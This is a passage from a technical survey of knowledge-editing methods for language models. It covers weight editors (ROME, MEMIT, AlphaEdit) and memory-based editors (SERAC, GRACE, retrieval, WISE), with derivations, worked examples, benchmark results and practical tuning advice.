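k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \kappa(c_j + s).
$$

Here $s$ is the subject's name, $c_j$ is one of $N = 50$ short random texts the model generated, and $\kappa$ is the input vector to the matrix $W$ at the last token of the combined text.

The value takes more work, because nobody knows in advance which vector will make later layers produce "English". ROME finds it by gradient descent on a candidate vector $z$, with all weights fixed. During this search, the software replaces the output of $W$ at the subject's last token with $z$ and lets the rest of the model run. The search minimises

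$$
\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log p_z(y_{\text{new}} \mid c_j + x) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_z(\cdot \mid e) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid e)\big),
$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\text{new}}$ is "English", $p_z$ gives the model's predictions with the substitution and $p$ those without it. The text $e$ is "Danielle Darrieux is a". The first term makes "English" likely in varied contexts. The second keeps the model's idea of what Darrieux is, so that she remains an actress after the edit. The best $z$ becomes the new value, $v_{\text{new}}$.

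It remains to find a change $\Delta$ to the matrix that makes $k$ return $v_{\text{new}}$. Many changes would do this. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the values of ordinary keys, which it collects by running the model on Wikipedia text. If these keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, the problem is

$$
\min_\Delta \|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (W + \Delta)k = v_{\text{new}}.
$$

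Let $r = v_{\text{new}} - Wk$ be the change that the key's value needs, and let $C = KK^\top$. This matrix, which the literature calls the key covariance although nobody subtracts the mean, records how strongly ordinary keys point in each direction. At the minimum, calculus with a Lagrange multiplier requires $\Delta C = a k^\top$ for some vector $a$, so $\Delta = a k^\top C^{-1}$. The condition $\Delta k = r$ then determines $a$, and the answer is

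$$
\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.
$$

This is a column vector times a row vector, hence "rank-one". The value of any other key $k'$ moves by

$$
\Delta k' = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{k^\top C^{-1} k}\; r .
$$

A gradient step on key $k$ moves the value for another key $k'$ in proportion to their plain overlap, $k \cdot k'$. ROME instead uses a weighted overlap that gives less weight to directions many ordinary keys share. If the keys for Darrieux and Montesquieu are similar mainly in ways common to most keys, Montesquieu's value moves less than it would after a gradient step.

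### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys and values have only two entries. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so it maps every key to itself. The key to edit is $(1,1)$, the wanted value is $(1,2)$, and the covariance is $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. Ordinary keys then tend to have larger components along $(1,0)$, the common direction, than along $(0,1)$, the rare one.

The needed change is $r = (0,1)$. We also have $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 1.25$, which gives

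$$
\Delta = \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The edited matrix returns exactly $(1,2)$ for the key $(1,1)$. The value of the common key $(1,0)$ moves by 0.2, and that of the rare key $(0,1)$ by 0.8. If $C$ were the identity matrix, both would move by 0.5. ROME thus puts most of the change on rare keys, which few other facts are likely to depend on.

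However, weighting by $C^{-1}$ makes an edit more sensitive to small variations in the key along rare directions. Suppose a new context shifts Darrieux's key to $(1, 0.5)$. The shifted key receives 0.6 of the intended change with $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, but would receive 0.75 with the identity. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which studies how well edits about the same subject generalise, criticises the use of $C^{-1}$ in such editors and proposes one without it.

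On CounterFact, ROME did well for a single edit, with 99.9% reliability and 99.1% generalisation on GPT-J. The edited model preferred the true answer on 78.9% of neighbourhood prompts, down from 83.0% before editing. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. It wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer both before and after the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and rated ROME's as more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than those from fine-tuning with capped weight changes.

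### MEMIT and the preservation penalty

ROME insists on the exact new value, which is awkward when thousands of edits compete for one matrix. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, turned the requirement into one side of a trade-off. For $n$ edits with keys $k_i$ and wanted values $v_i$, MEMIT solves

$$
\min_\Delta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|(W+\Delta)k_i - v_i\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta k\|^2 .
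$$

The sum measures how far the new values miss their targets. The last term is the preservation penalty, the average disturbance to ordinary keys $k$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Put the edit keys into the columns of $K_1$ and the needed changes $v_i - Wk_i$ into the columns of $R$, and let $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$. The solution is

$$
\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.
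$$

MEMIT's solution has the same form as MALMEN's, except that it uses $C_0$ in place of a penalty that treats all directions alike. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as balancing the same goals, ROME with an exact constraint and MEMIT with least squares.

The difference is easy to see in the two-dimensional example. If $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, then

$$
\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1/9 & 4/9 \end{pmatrix}.
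$$

The output for $(1,1)$ moves from $(1,1)$ to $(1, 14/9)$, which is 5/9 of the way to the target. For a single edit, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by $q/(1+q)$, where $q = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$, which is 1.25 here. If $\lambda$ were ten times as large, the output would move about 11% of the way, and if it were ten times smaller, about 93%. In ROME, the overall size of $C$ cancels out.

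MEMIT makes up some of the shortfall by editing several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It searches for a vector that would produce the new answer if it appeared at the subject's last token after layer 8. Then it edits layer 3 to supply one sixth of the required change, runs the model again to measure what is still missing, edits layer 4 to supply one fifth of the remainder, and so on until layer 8, which has to supply whatever is left. If every layer achieved only 5/9 of its share, and the contributions simply added up, the six layers would cover about 82% of the required change.

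Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch. Reliability was 98.9%, generalisation 88.6% and the neighbourhood score 73.7%, down from 83.5% for the base model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three. ROME generalised better than MEMIT for small numbers of edits, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint. However, its performance was already falling at 32 edits.

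### AlphaEdit and the null space

MEMIT's penalty limits changes to the values of ordinary keys but does not prevent them. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the update to directions in which ordinary keys have no component. If $K_0$ contains the keys to preserve, the update must satisfy $\Delta K_0 = 0$. The edited matrix then gives $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, so every preserved key keeps its old value.

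To enforce this, AlphaEdit finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which are directions at right angles to each other. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the preserved keys point that way. An eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key does. If the columns of $\hat{U}$ are the directions with eigenvalue zero, the matrix $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$ removes everything else from a vector. Any update of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies the requirement, since $PK_0 = 0$. This makes the preservation penalty unnecessary, and AlphaEdit solves

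$$
\min_\Delta \; \|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 ,
$$

where $V_1$ holds the wanted values and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits. The second term limits the size of the update, and the third protects facts that the editor has already changed. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the update to add to $W$ is

$$
\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.
$$

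Suppose all preserved keys in the two-dimensional example lie along $(1,0)$. Then $P = \mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. Without the size limit, and with no earlier edits, the update is

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The table compares this with the other solutions.

| Method | Share of the wanted change achieved | Movement of common key (1,0) | Movement of rare key (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
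| ROME, covariance diag(4,1) | 100% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| ROME, identity covariance | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MEMIT, penalty matrix diag(4,1) | 56% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| AlphaEdit without the size limit | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit with the size limit | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

AlphaEdit leaves the common direction unchanged and makes the whole change along the rare one. This is harmless if no other fact depends on the rare direction. But in the original example, with covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, ordinary keys have some component along $(0,1)$. Both eigenvalues are above zero, so there is no null space and an exact projection would allow no edit. Treating the smaller eigenvalue as zero would still give the update above, but the total squared disturbance to ordinary keys would then be 1.0, compared with 0.8 for ROME.

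Real models pose the same problem. There are typically 100,000 preserved keys, several times the number of entries in each key, so together they are likely to have some component in every direction. *EvoEdit* (2025) notes that the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$ are rarely exactly zero, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) that the matrix has full rank. Fang and colleagues therefore count every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as empty. The preserved keys still have small components in those directions, so the update can change the values associated with those keys. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* found more drift on unrelated prompts after AlphaEdit than after MEMIT.

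The projection also makes some facts hard to edit, because it removes part of the edit key. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that this weakens edits whose keys lie mostly along common directions. If the key in the example were $(1, 0.1)$, the full change would need a matrix entry of 10, and with the size limit, AlphaEdit would make only about 1% of that change.

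Fang and colleagues reported large gains over earlier weight editors when they made 2,000 edits in sequence. But the projection may not explain all of the gains, since the size limit and the eigenvalue threshold also affect how much the model changes. *FisherEdit* (2026) uses controlled comparisons to separate the effects of the three.

### Whether facts have a location

ROME and MEMIT work, but this does not show that causal tracing finds the right layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between tracing and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at nine layers. If a fact is stored where tracing locates it, edits there should work best.

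At layer 6, ROME's usual layer for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with strong tracing effects at that layer (a correlation of -0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The first percentage is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from failures at that layer. However, Hase and colleagues also found no useful connection when they measured generalisation or the effect on neighbouring subjects, or when they used MEMIT or fine-tuning. Even when they redesigned the task to resemble tracing, by training the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject, tracing explained only an additional 3% of the variation.

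Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some of them happen to store it. Each layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. On this view, tracing shows where information passes through the model but doesn't show where an edit would be most effective. They do accept the other conclusion drawn from tracing, that the subject's last token is a good place to edit.

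Meng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they varied which layers MEMIT edited. Edits to late feed-forward layers, where tracing effects were small, did considerably worse than edits to the middle layers. But they averaged over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual ones. Averaged tracing may well help rule out regions of a model that are poor places to edit, even if tracing one fact doesn't help find the best layer for editing it.

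Individual traces also vary with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. An editor who followed the traces would change a different matrix depending on the wording, even though the edit is meant to work for all wordings.

The most useful work on choosing a layer measures where edits succeed rather than where facts are stored. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited every test fact at every layer using R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole test set. On GPT-2 XL, the single layer reached 99.9% reliability on zsRE and 98.7% on CounterFact, compared with 100% on both when the layer was chosen separately for each fact. The gap was larger on WikiBio,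 a set of longer biographical texts, where the single layer reached 82.6% and the separate choices reached 89.0%. Because the separate choices were made after seeing the results, these gaps overstate what a user could gain in practice.

The good layers were much the same across test sets but differed between models. This means that one can find them with a small sample. Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues propose a quicker score based on gradients. For layer $l$, with weights $\theta_l$, it is

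$$
\text{score}(l) = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_l} L(x_i, y_{\text{old},i}) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_l} L(x_i, y_{\text{new},i}),
$$

where $L$ is the usual loss and the sum runs over sample edits. The score is high when the old and the new answers both depend strongly on the layer, through the same weights. It ran at least 30 times faster than trying every layer.

The layers it selected for GPT-2 XL usually gave better results than those from causal tracing, but the average gain in the combined score was only 1.9%. Tracing did better than random choice, so it is of some use when averaged over a sample. How much the choice matters depends on the model. On zsRE, using random layers lowered reliability by 13 percentage points and generalisation by 22 for GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.5 and 9 points for Llama-2-7B.

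Other studies from 2026 give tracing mixed support. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing strength and edit success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where tracing effects had faded. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that positions with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits, but this too is a comparison of averages.

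### What the subject-relation-object form leaves out

Weight editing requires a fact to have a subject, a relation and an object, such as Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue and English. The key comes from the subject, and the value must encode the relation and the object. Many useful corrections fit this form. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to add the results of the US elections of November 2022 to GPT-J, with 100% reliability and 94% generalisation. In another test, they inserted the constellations of 289 stars, which raised the model's accuracy from 53% to 86%.

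The edit depends less on the relation than on the subject. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at "Darrieux" cannot depend on the words after it. The edited matrix therefore returns nearly the same new value whether the sentence continues with "spoke the language", "was born in" or "never learned". Only later layers can distinguish these cases. This may be why GPT-J placed her birth in London after MEMIT's edit. It also fits the finding in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) that edited models still answer "English" when the prompt says that her mother tongue "is not".

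Reversed questions fail because their subject has a different key. If an edit changes the value stored under the key for Tim Cook, the model still retrieves Apple's old value when a question begins with Apple. Meng and colleagues treat "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts that need separate edits.

Long passages are also harder for this method because the search for a value adjusts one vector at one token, and that vector has to make every word of the new text likely. "English" is much easier to produce this way than a paragraph with several people, dates and places, most of which have keys of their own. WikiBio's lower scores with GPT-2 XL are consistent with this, although Llama-2-7B reached 99.1% on the same set with its best single layer. Splitting a passage into short facts makes each edit easier but loses the connections between the facts.

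Some statements have no named subject. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, takes ROME's key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action. For commonsense statements, Abdali and colleagues describe an extension of MEMIT that can take the key from the subject, verb or object. Its developers found commonsense knowledge mostly in early layers. Rules are even harder to edit because the same rule may appear as a formula, a description or a particular instance. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and descriptions in GPT-J to layers 2 to 4, but instances to layers 13 to 15, so its method updates two groups of layers separately. Given the doubts about tracing, the peaks it finds are weak evidence on their own that these are the best layers to edit.

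### Choosing the layer, the penalty and the batch

Published settings for exactly the same model are a reasonable place to start, but they do not always transfer even between versions of one model. *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to choose MEMIT's layers, found that the strongest effect in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. For a new model, the safest approach is to test edits at several layers on a sample of the requests and keep the layer that does best on rewordings and neighbours. Reliability alone is a poor guide because ROME can force the new answer at almost any layer. A badly chosen layer is more likely to cause failures on rewordings than on the original prompt.

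ROME has no penalty to set, but MEMIT's results depend heavily on its penalty, $\lambda$. Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX, while *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used 4,000 for LLaMA. The right value depends on the size of a model's key vectors, so it is meaningful only for that model. If $\lambda$ is too high, the model keeps giving the old answer, and if it is too low, the new answer appears but unrelated behaviour changes.

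The second error is easy to miss. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* varied $\lambda$ for 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| λ | Neighbourhood prompts on which the model prefers the true answer | Prompts outside the edit scope with the same most likely next token as before | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |
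| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 0.127 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |

The usual neighbourhood score hardly changes, but at the standard setting the model's most likely next token changes on about a quarter of the prompts. Anyone tuning $\lambda$ should therefore compare the edited model's predictions with those of the base model. A sensible rule is to raise $\lambda$ until reliability begins to fall.

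The right penalty weight $\lambda$ depends on batch size. In MEMIT's formula, $K_1K_1^\top$ grows with every edit in the batch but $C_0$ stays the same, so a $\lambda$ that suits thousands of edits can be too strong for one. This may explain why *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found MEMIT less reliable than ROME when editing GPT-J one fact at a time. ROME's exact constraint is the simpler choice for a single correction, while MEMIT can make hundreds of corrections in one batch if they are ready together. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, including 6.5 hours searching for values, which can be done in parallel.

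A batch also needs checking for conflicting edits. The MEMIT paper removed requests that gave two different answers for the same subject and relation, but edits to two different relations of one subject can also conflict. By the formula for the key, "Darrieux's mother tongue is English" and "Darrieux was born in London" have the same key but different wanted values. Least squares then fits the average of the two values, so each edit gets at most half of its own change plus half of the other's. As a result, one or both edits fail, although each works alone. Searching for one value that satisfies both requests would avoid the conflict.

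If a model produces gibberish after a single edit, the likely cause is a different fault. ROME divides by $k^\top C^{-1}k$, which is safe as long as both keys are the same. If the code uses the averaged key in one place and the key from a single prompt in the other, the divisor can be close to zero, which makes the update enormous. R-ROME fixes this by using the averaged key throughout. To catch such an update before adding it to the weights, one can compare the size of $\Delta$ with that of earlier edits.

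## Memory-based editing with stored corrections

A memory-based editor keeps its corrections in a store, whereas a weight editor has to fit each new fact into a matrix shared with many other facts. The memory-based editor's gate routes each question to either the base model or another component.

Let $g(z, x)$ be the gate's score for how well edit $z$ matches question $x$, $z^*$ the edit with the highest score, and $\tau$ the threshold. If $h$ is the component that produces the new answer, the edited model is

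$$
E(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge \tau,\\ B(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

| Design | What it stores | How the gate decides | Where the new answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | The text of each edit | A trained classifier compares the edit with the question | A small second model reads both |
| GRACE | Vectors from inside the model, each with a radius | Distance to the nearest stored vector | A stored vector replaces one layer's output |
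| SCR | The text of each edit | A similarity search, then the base model's own judgement | The base model reads the edit in its prompt |
| WISE | A retrained copy of one weight matrix | How far the copy's output differs from the original's | The copy takes the original's place |

### SERAC

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, proposed SERAC a year after MEND. It handles the Darrieux edit as follows:

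1. The user adds the text of the edit to the store. This requires no computation on the base model and takes about 3 kilobytes.
2. When a question arrives, the scope classifier estimates, for each stored edit, the probability that the question falls within its scope.
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the software joins that edit to the question and passes both to the counterfactual model, a small language model that answers as if the edit were true. Otherwise the question goes to the base model.

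The classifier and the counterfactual model train separately on a set of example edits. For an edit $z$, a question $x_{\text{in}}$ inside its scope and a question $x_{\text{out}}$ outside it, the classifier's loss is

$$
-\log g(z, x_{\text{in}}) - \log\big(1 - g(z, x_{\text{out}})\big).
$$

The counterfactual model is trained with the usual loss to predict the right answer from the edit and the question. Neither this model nor the scope classifier needs the base model's weights, so one trained editor can work with several base models. The order of the edits doesn't matter, because each one is a separate entry in the store.

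The original tests applied ten edits at once to a T5 model with 770 million weights. SERAC answered 98.6% of in-scope questions correctly and changed 0.9% of out-of-scope answers, compared with 82.3% and 18.7% for MEND. On a harder set, which included consequences of the edits and closely related questions outside their scope, SERAC's figures were 91.3% and 2.8%. When Mitchell and colleagues kept SERAC's gate but put the retrieved edit in the base model's prompt, success on the harder set was only 27.8%. The T5 model made little use of a fact in its prompt, so SERAC needed a second model trained to use the retrieved edits.

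### GRACE and its radii

In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) attached GRACE's list of corrections to one layer and gave each entry a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model processed the edited question. The value is a vector to use as the layer's output, which GRACE finds by 100 steps of gradient descent on that vector alone. In a model that generates text from left to right, GRACE uses the last token of the prompt for both the key and the value.

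If a new question's vector lies within the radius of the nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output.

New edits can change the radii of old ones. GRACE adds an entry with the default radius if the distance between the new key and the nearest old key is greater than the old key's radius plus the default radius. If the new key is closer than that and both edits have the same answer, GRACE increases the old radius by the default radius and adds no entry. If the answers differ, it adds an entry for the new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

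Suppose two keys are 4 apart and the default radius is 3. Their ranges would overlap, since 3 + 3 is more than 4. If their answers differ, each radius shrinks to 2. If the answers agree, the first radius grows to 6, which covers the second question.

The split can stop the earlier edit from working on some rewordings. For example, the first key might be at 0 on a line and the second at 4. A rewording of the first question at −2.5 gets the new answer while the first key's radius is 3. After the split, that rewording is out of range and gets the old answer again, although the first edit's key and value are unchanged.

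Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE corrections, one after another, to a T5 model with 60 million weights. GRACE needed only 137 keys because edits with the same answer could share an entry. The edited model had an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, of 0.96 on the corrected questions. Its score on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69.

GRACE did much worse on rewordings in larger models. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 93% reliability, 100% locality and 8% generalisation after 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-2-7B with GRACE. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) reports that most rewordings lay outside the radius of the matching key, and that even a radius of 15 improved generalisation only slightly.

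This is probably because the key comes from a single token. The vector at the last token mainly helps the model predict the next word, and two questions with the same meaning can have quite different vectors there. The narrow match also explains the perfect locality, since a question outside every radius is processed with the original weights and its answer cannot change. Widening the radii enough to match all rewordings would also match unrelated questions.

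### Retrieval into the prompt

The simplest way to store corrections is as a list of sentences that the software places before each question. This works for a few edits, but at 15 tokens per sentence, 10,000 edits would add 150,000 tokens to every prompt. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik therefore also tested a version that retrieves only the four edits most similar to the question (*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, 2025). They chose four because the most complicated questions in their test sets depended on four edits.

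IKE adds worked examples to the prompt to show the model which prompts an edit should affect. Suppose an example begins with the invented fact that Léon Blum's mother tongue was Spanish. A "copy" example repeats that sentence with its new answer. An "update" example contains a reworded question about which language he spoke, also answered "Spanish". A "retain" example contains a question about Montesquieu, answered "French". The real edit and question come after these examples. IKE has no separate gate for checking whether the edit applies, so the model has to infer this from the examples.

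*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 99.6% reliability and 99.2% generalisation for IKE on zsRE with Llama-2-7B, but only 64.1% locality. Adding more "retain" examples doesn't fully fix this, because too many can push the model back to its old answer, as *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. The retriever in that paper learns how many examples each question needs. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an in-context editor to balance reliability, generalisation and locality. For models that also take images, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) stores a text summary of the relevant visual details with each edit and adds a gate.

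SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning), which He and colleagues proposed, needs no worked examples and no training. It has three steps:

1. A retriever finds the stored facts whose wording is most similar in meaning to the question.
2. The base model reads these facts and the question, and returns the fact that best matches what the question asks, or "no relevant fact".
3. If it returns a fact, the model answers the question with that fact in the prompt. Otherwise it answers the question alone.

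The second step is necessary because a similarity score cannot reliably tell which questions about a subject the stored edit answers. "Where was Danielle Darrieux born?" is close to the stored sentence about her mother tongue, but the edit doesn't answer it. He et al. found that questions about another attribute of an edited subject were so similar to the stored fact that no threshold would have separated them well from in-scope questions.

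### WISE

WISE copies the second feed-forward matrix of one layer, usually in the later part of the model, and trains the copy on the edits. The original matrix $W$ stays as it was. For a question with key $k$ at that layer, the gate measures how differently the copy $W'$ responds:

$$
a(x) = \|(W' - W)k\|.
$$

Before any edit, the two matrices are equal and $a(x)$ is zero for every question. Training on the Darrieux edit raises $a$ for her key and, to some extent, for similar keys. WISE records the smallest value of $a$ among all edits so far and uses the copy for any question whose $a(x)$ exceeds that value. One edit with an unusually low value therefore lowers the threshold for the whole store.

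To keep edited and unrelated questions apart, WISE adds a term to the training loss:

$$
\max(0, a(x_{\text{out}}) - \alpha) + \max(0, \beta - a(x_{\text{edit}})) + \max\big(0, \gamma - (a(x_{\text{edit}}) - a(x_{\text{out}}))\big).
$$

The training loss penalises values of $a(x)$ above $\alpha$ for unrelated questions, values below $\beta$ for edited questions, and any gap between the two smaller than $\gamma$. When there are many edits, WISE divides them into groups and trains a separate copy on each group, changing only a random part of each matrix. It then merges the copies. Alternatively, it keeps several copies and uses the one with the largest $a(x)$ for each question.

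In the original tests on Llama-2-7B, WISE had 98% reliability, 92% generalisation and 100% locality after one zsRE edit. After 1,000 edits, the scores were 77%, 72% and 100%, but locality was only 72% without the extra loss term. The version with several copies averaged 73% over the three scores after 3,000 edits, and would have averaged 82% if the gate had always picked the right copy.

When He and colleagues later ran WISE on Llama-2 with zsRE, the gate sent only about 30% of tokens through the correct matrix. The edits also interfere with one another, because they share the copy's weights. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models*, found that the first 50 edits lost on average 36% of their reliability and 33% of their generalisation by the time WISE had made 3,000. In one of their examples, after successive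 edits with the answers "Swan River" and "Smith River", the model answered "Smithan River".

Xu and colleagues' own method, KDE, keeps the copy and the gate but removes from each gradient the part that lies along the keys of earlier edits. They also found that training the gate eventually makes it harder to learn new facts. After 2,000 edits, reliability was 70% and locality 79% with the gate's loss term, but 93% and 89% without it. KDE therefore trains the gate and the edits together at first, and later only the edits. On Llama-2-7B, it reached 95% reliability and 86% generalisation after 1,000 zsRE edits, although locality fell to 94%.

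### Why text carries consequences better

To answer "Does Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue descend from Latin?", a model has to combine the edited fact, that her mother tongue is English, with its own knowledge that English is a Germanic language. If the edit is in the prompt, every layer can attend to it, and the model can reason from it as it would from any other text. GRACE's stored vector was trained only to produce "English", so if it took effect on this question, it would probably produce "English" again.

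*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested this difference. It stored facts about a user, such as a dog's name, as vectors to add to the activations of two models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The dog's name, "Pepper", became likely only in the last sixth of the layers, too late for the earlier layers to use it. When asked for the name, a model typically replied "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". On balanced yes/no questions about the facts, the stored vectors never raised accuracy above the 50% the models scored without them. With the same facts in the prompt, accuracy was 94%.

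*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) compares several editors, including Singh's own, INLAY, on RippleEdits, a test set that covers the consequences of each edit and other facts about the same subject. INLAY stores the answer's tokens and, when its gate opens, raises the score of each in turn. The table gives the percentages of correct answers from 100 edits. All methods were tested on the same subjects.

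| Method | GPT-J: consequences | GPT-J: other facts about the subject | Qwen2.5-7B: consequences | Qwen2.5-7B: other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6 | 17.0 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Retrieval into the prompt | 45.7 | 27.6 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| WISE | 47.7 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 32.5 |
| INLAY | 31.3 | 5.1 | 34.6 | 17.0 |
| ROME | 16.6 | 6.3 | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0 | 8.2 | 20.6 | 9.3 |

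On GPT-J, WISE did slightly better than retrieval on the consequences of edits, but it lost more than half of the correct answers on other facts. On Qwen, it carried over almost none of the consequences. WISE accumulated its edits, whereas the other methods started afresh for each one. Only retrieval did well on both models without lowering accuracy on other facts.

Even so, the model got over half of the consequences wrong with the fact in the prompt. Questions that chain several facts together are harder still. On MQuAKE, a set of such questions, Pohl and colleagues tested GPT-J after 16 edits at once and measured 21.3% for retrieval, 15.3% for MEMIT and 5.0% for the unedited model. A single search can miss a later link in the chain because the question doesn't name that link's subject. Singh tried answering one link at a time. This scored only 5.0% at first because the procedure stopped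 whenever a link had no stored edit. When the base model answered those links instead, the score rose to 47.5%.

### How gate errors limit every design

An in-scope question gets the new answer only if the gate opens and the answering component then succeeds. If the gate opens for 95% of in-scope questions and the component answers 90% of those correctly, the success rate is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. A perfect answering component would raise it only to 95%.

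The original SERAC tests measured the gate and the counterfactual model separately. On easy rewordings, the gate was right 98.5% of the time and the counterfactual model 99.6%. On harder in-scope questions, such as those about an edit's consequences, the counterfactual model was right 98.7% of the time but the gate only 85.5%. Multiplying these last two figures gives a combined accuracy of about 84%, with nearly all the failures due to the gate.

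SERAC's gate can use a faster or a slower classifier. The faster one turns the edit and the question into one vector each and compares them, but single vectors may barely distinguish "105,000 coronavirus deaths" from "111,000 coronavirus deaths". The slower one processes both texts together, which raised success on the harder set from 92.1% to 98.3% and reduced changes outside the scope from 2.9% to 0.9%. However, it has to run once for every stored edit, so it needs more computation as edits are added.

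Even a low rate of false openings can matter. If the gate opens wrongly on 1% of a million unrelated questions, 10,000 answers may change. If the same traffic includes 1,000 questions about edited facts and the gate opens for 950 of them, more than nine in ten of its openings are wrong. The false-opening rate also tends to rise with the number of edits. If each stored edit independently has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching a question, 1,000 edits give a rate of about 1%.

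A false opening doesn't always change the answer. In the tests with stored vectors, the gate opened on 3.5% of unrelated prompts in the smaller model and 4.0% in the larger one, but about 98% of the replies were the same as without the memory. But in SERAC, a false opening on a closely related out-of-scope question would nearly always give a wrong answer, because its counterfactual model answered only 4.2% of such questions correctly.

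Most gates fail on these related questions. INLAY's gate opened on 97% of questions about an edited subject that the edit should not have affected. After Singh added a check that the question concerned the same relation as the edit, the gate still opened on 67%. Shared words cause similar errors, and *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing editors with questions that resemble the edit in wording but ask for different information.

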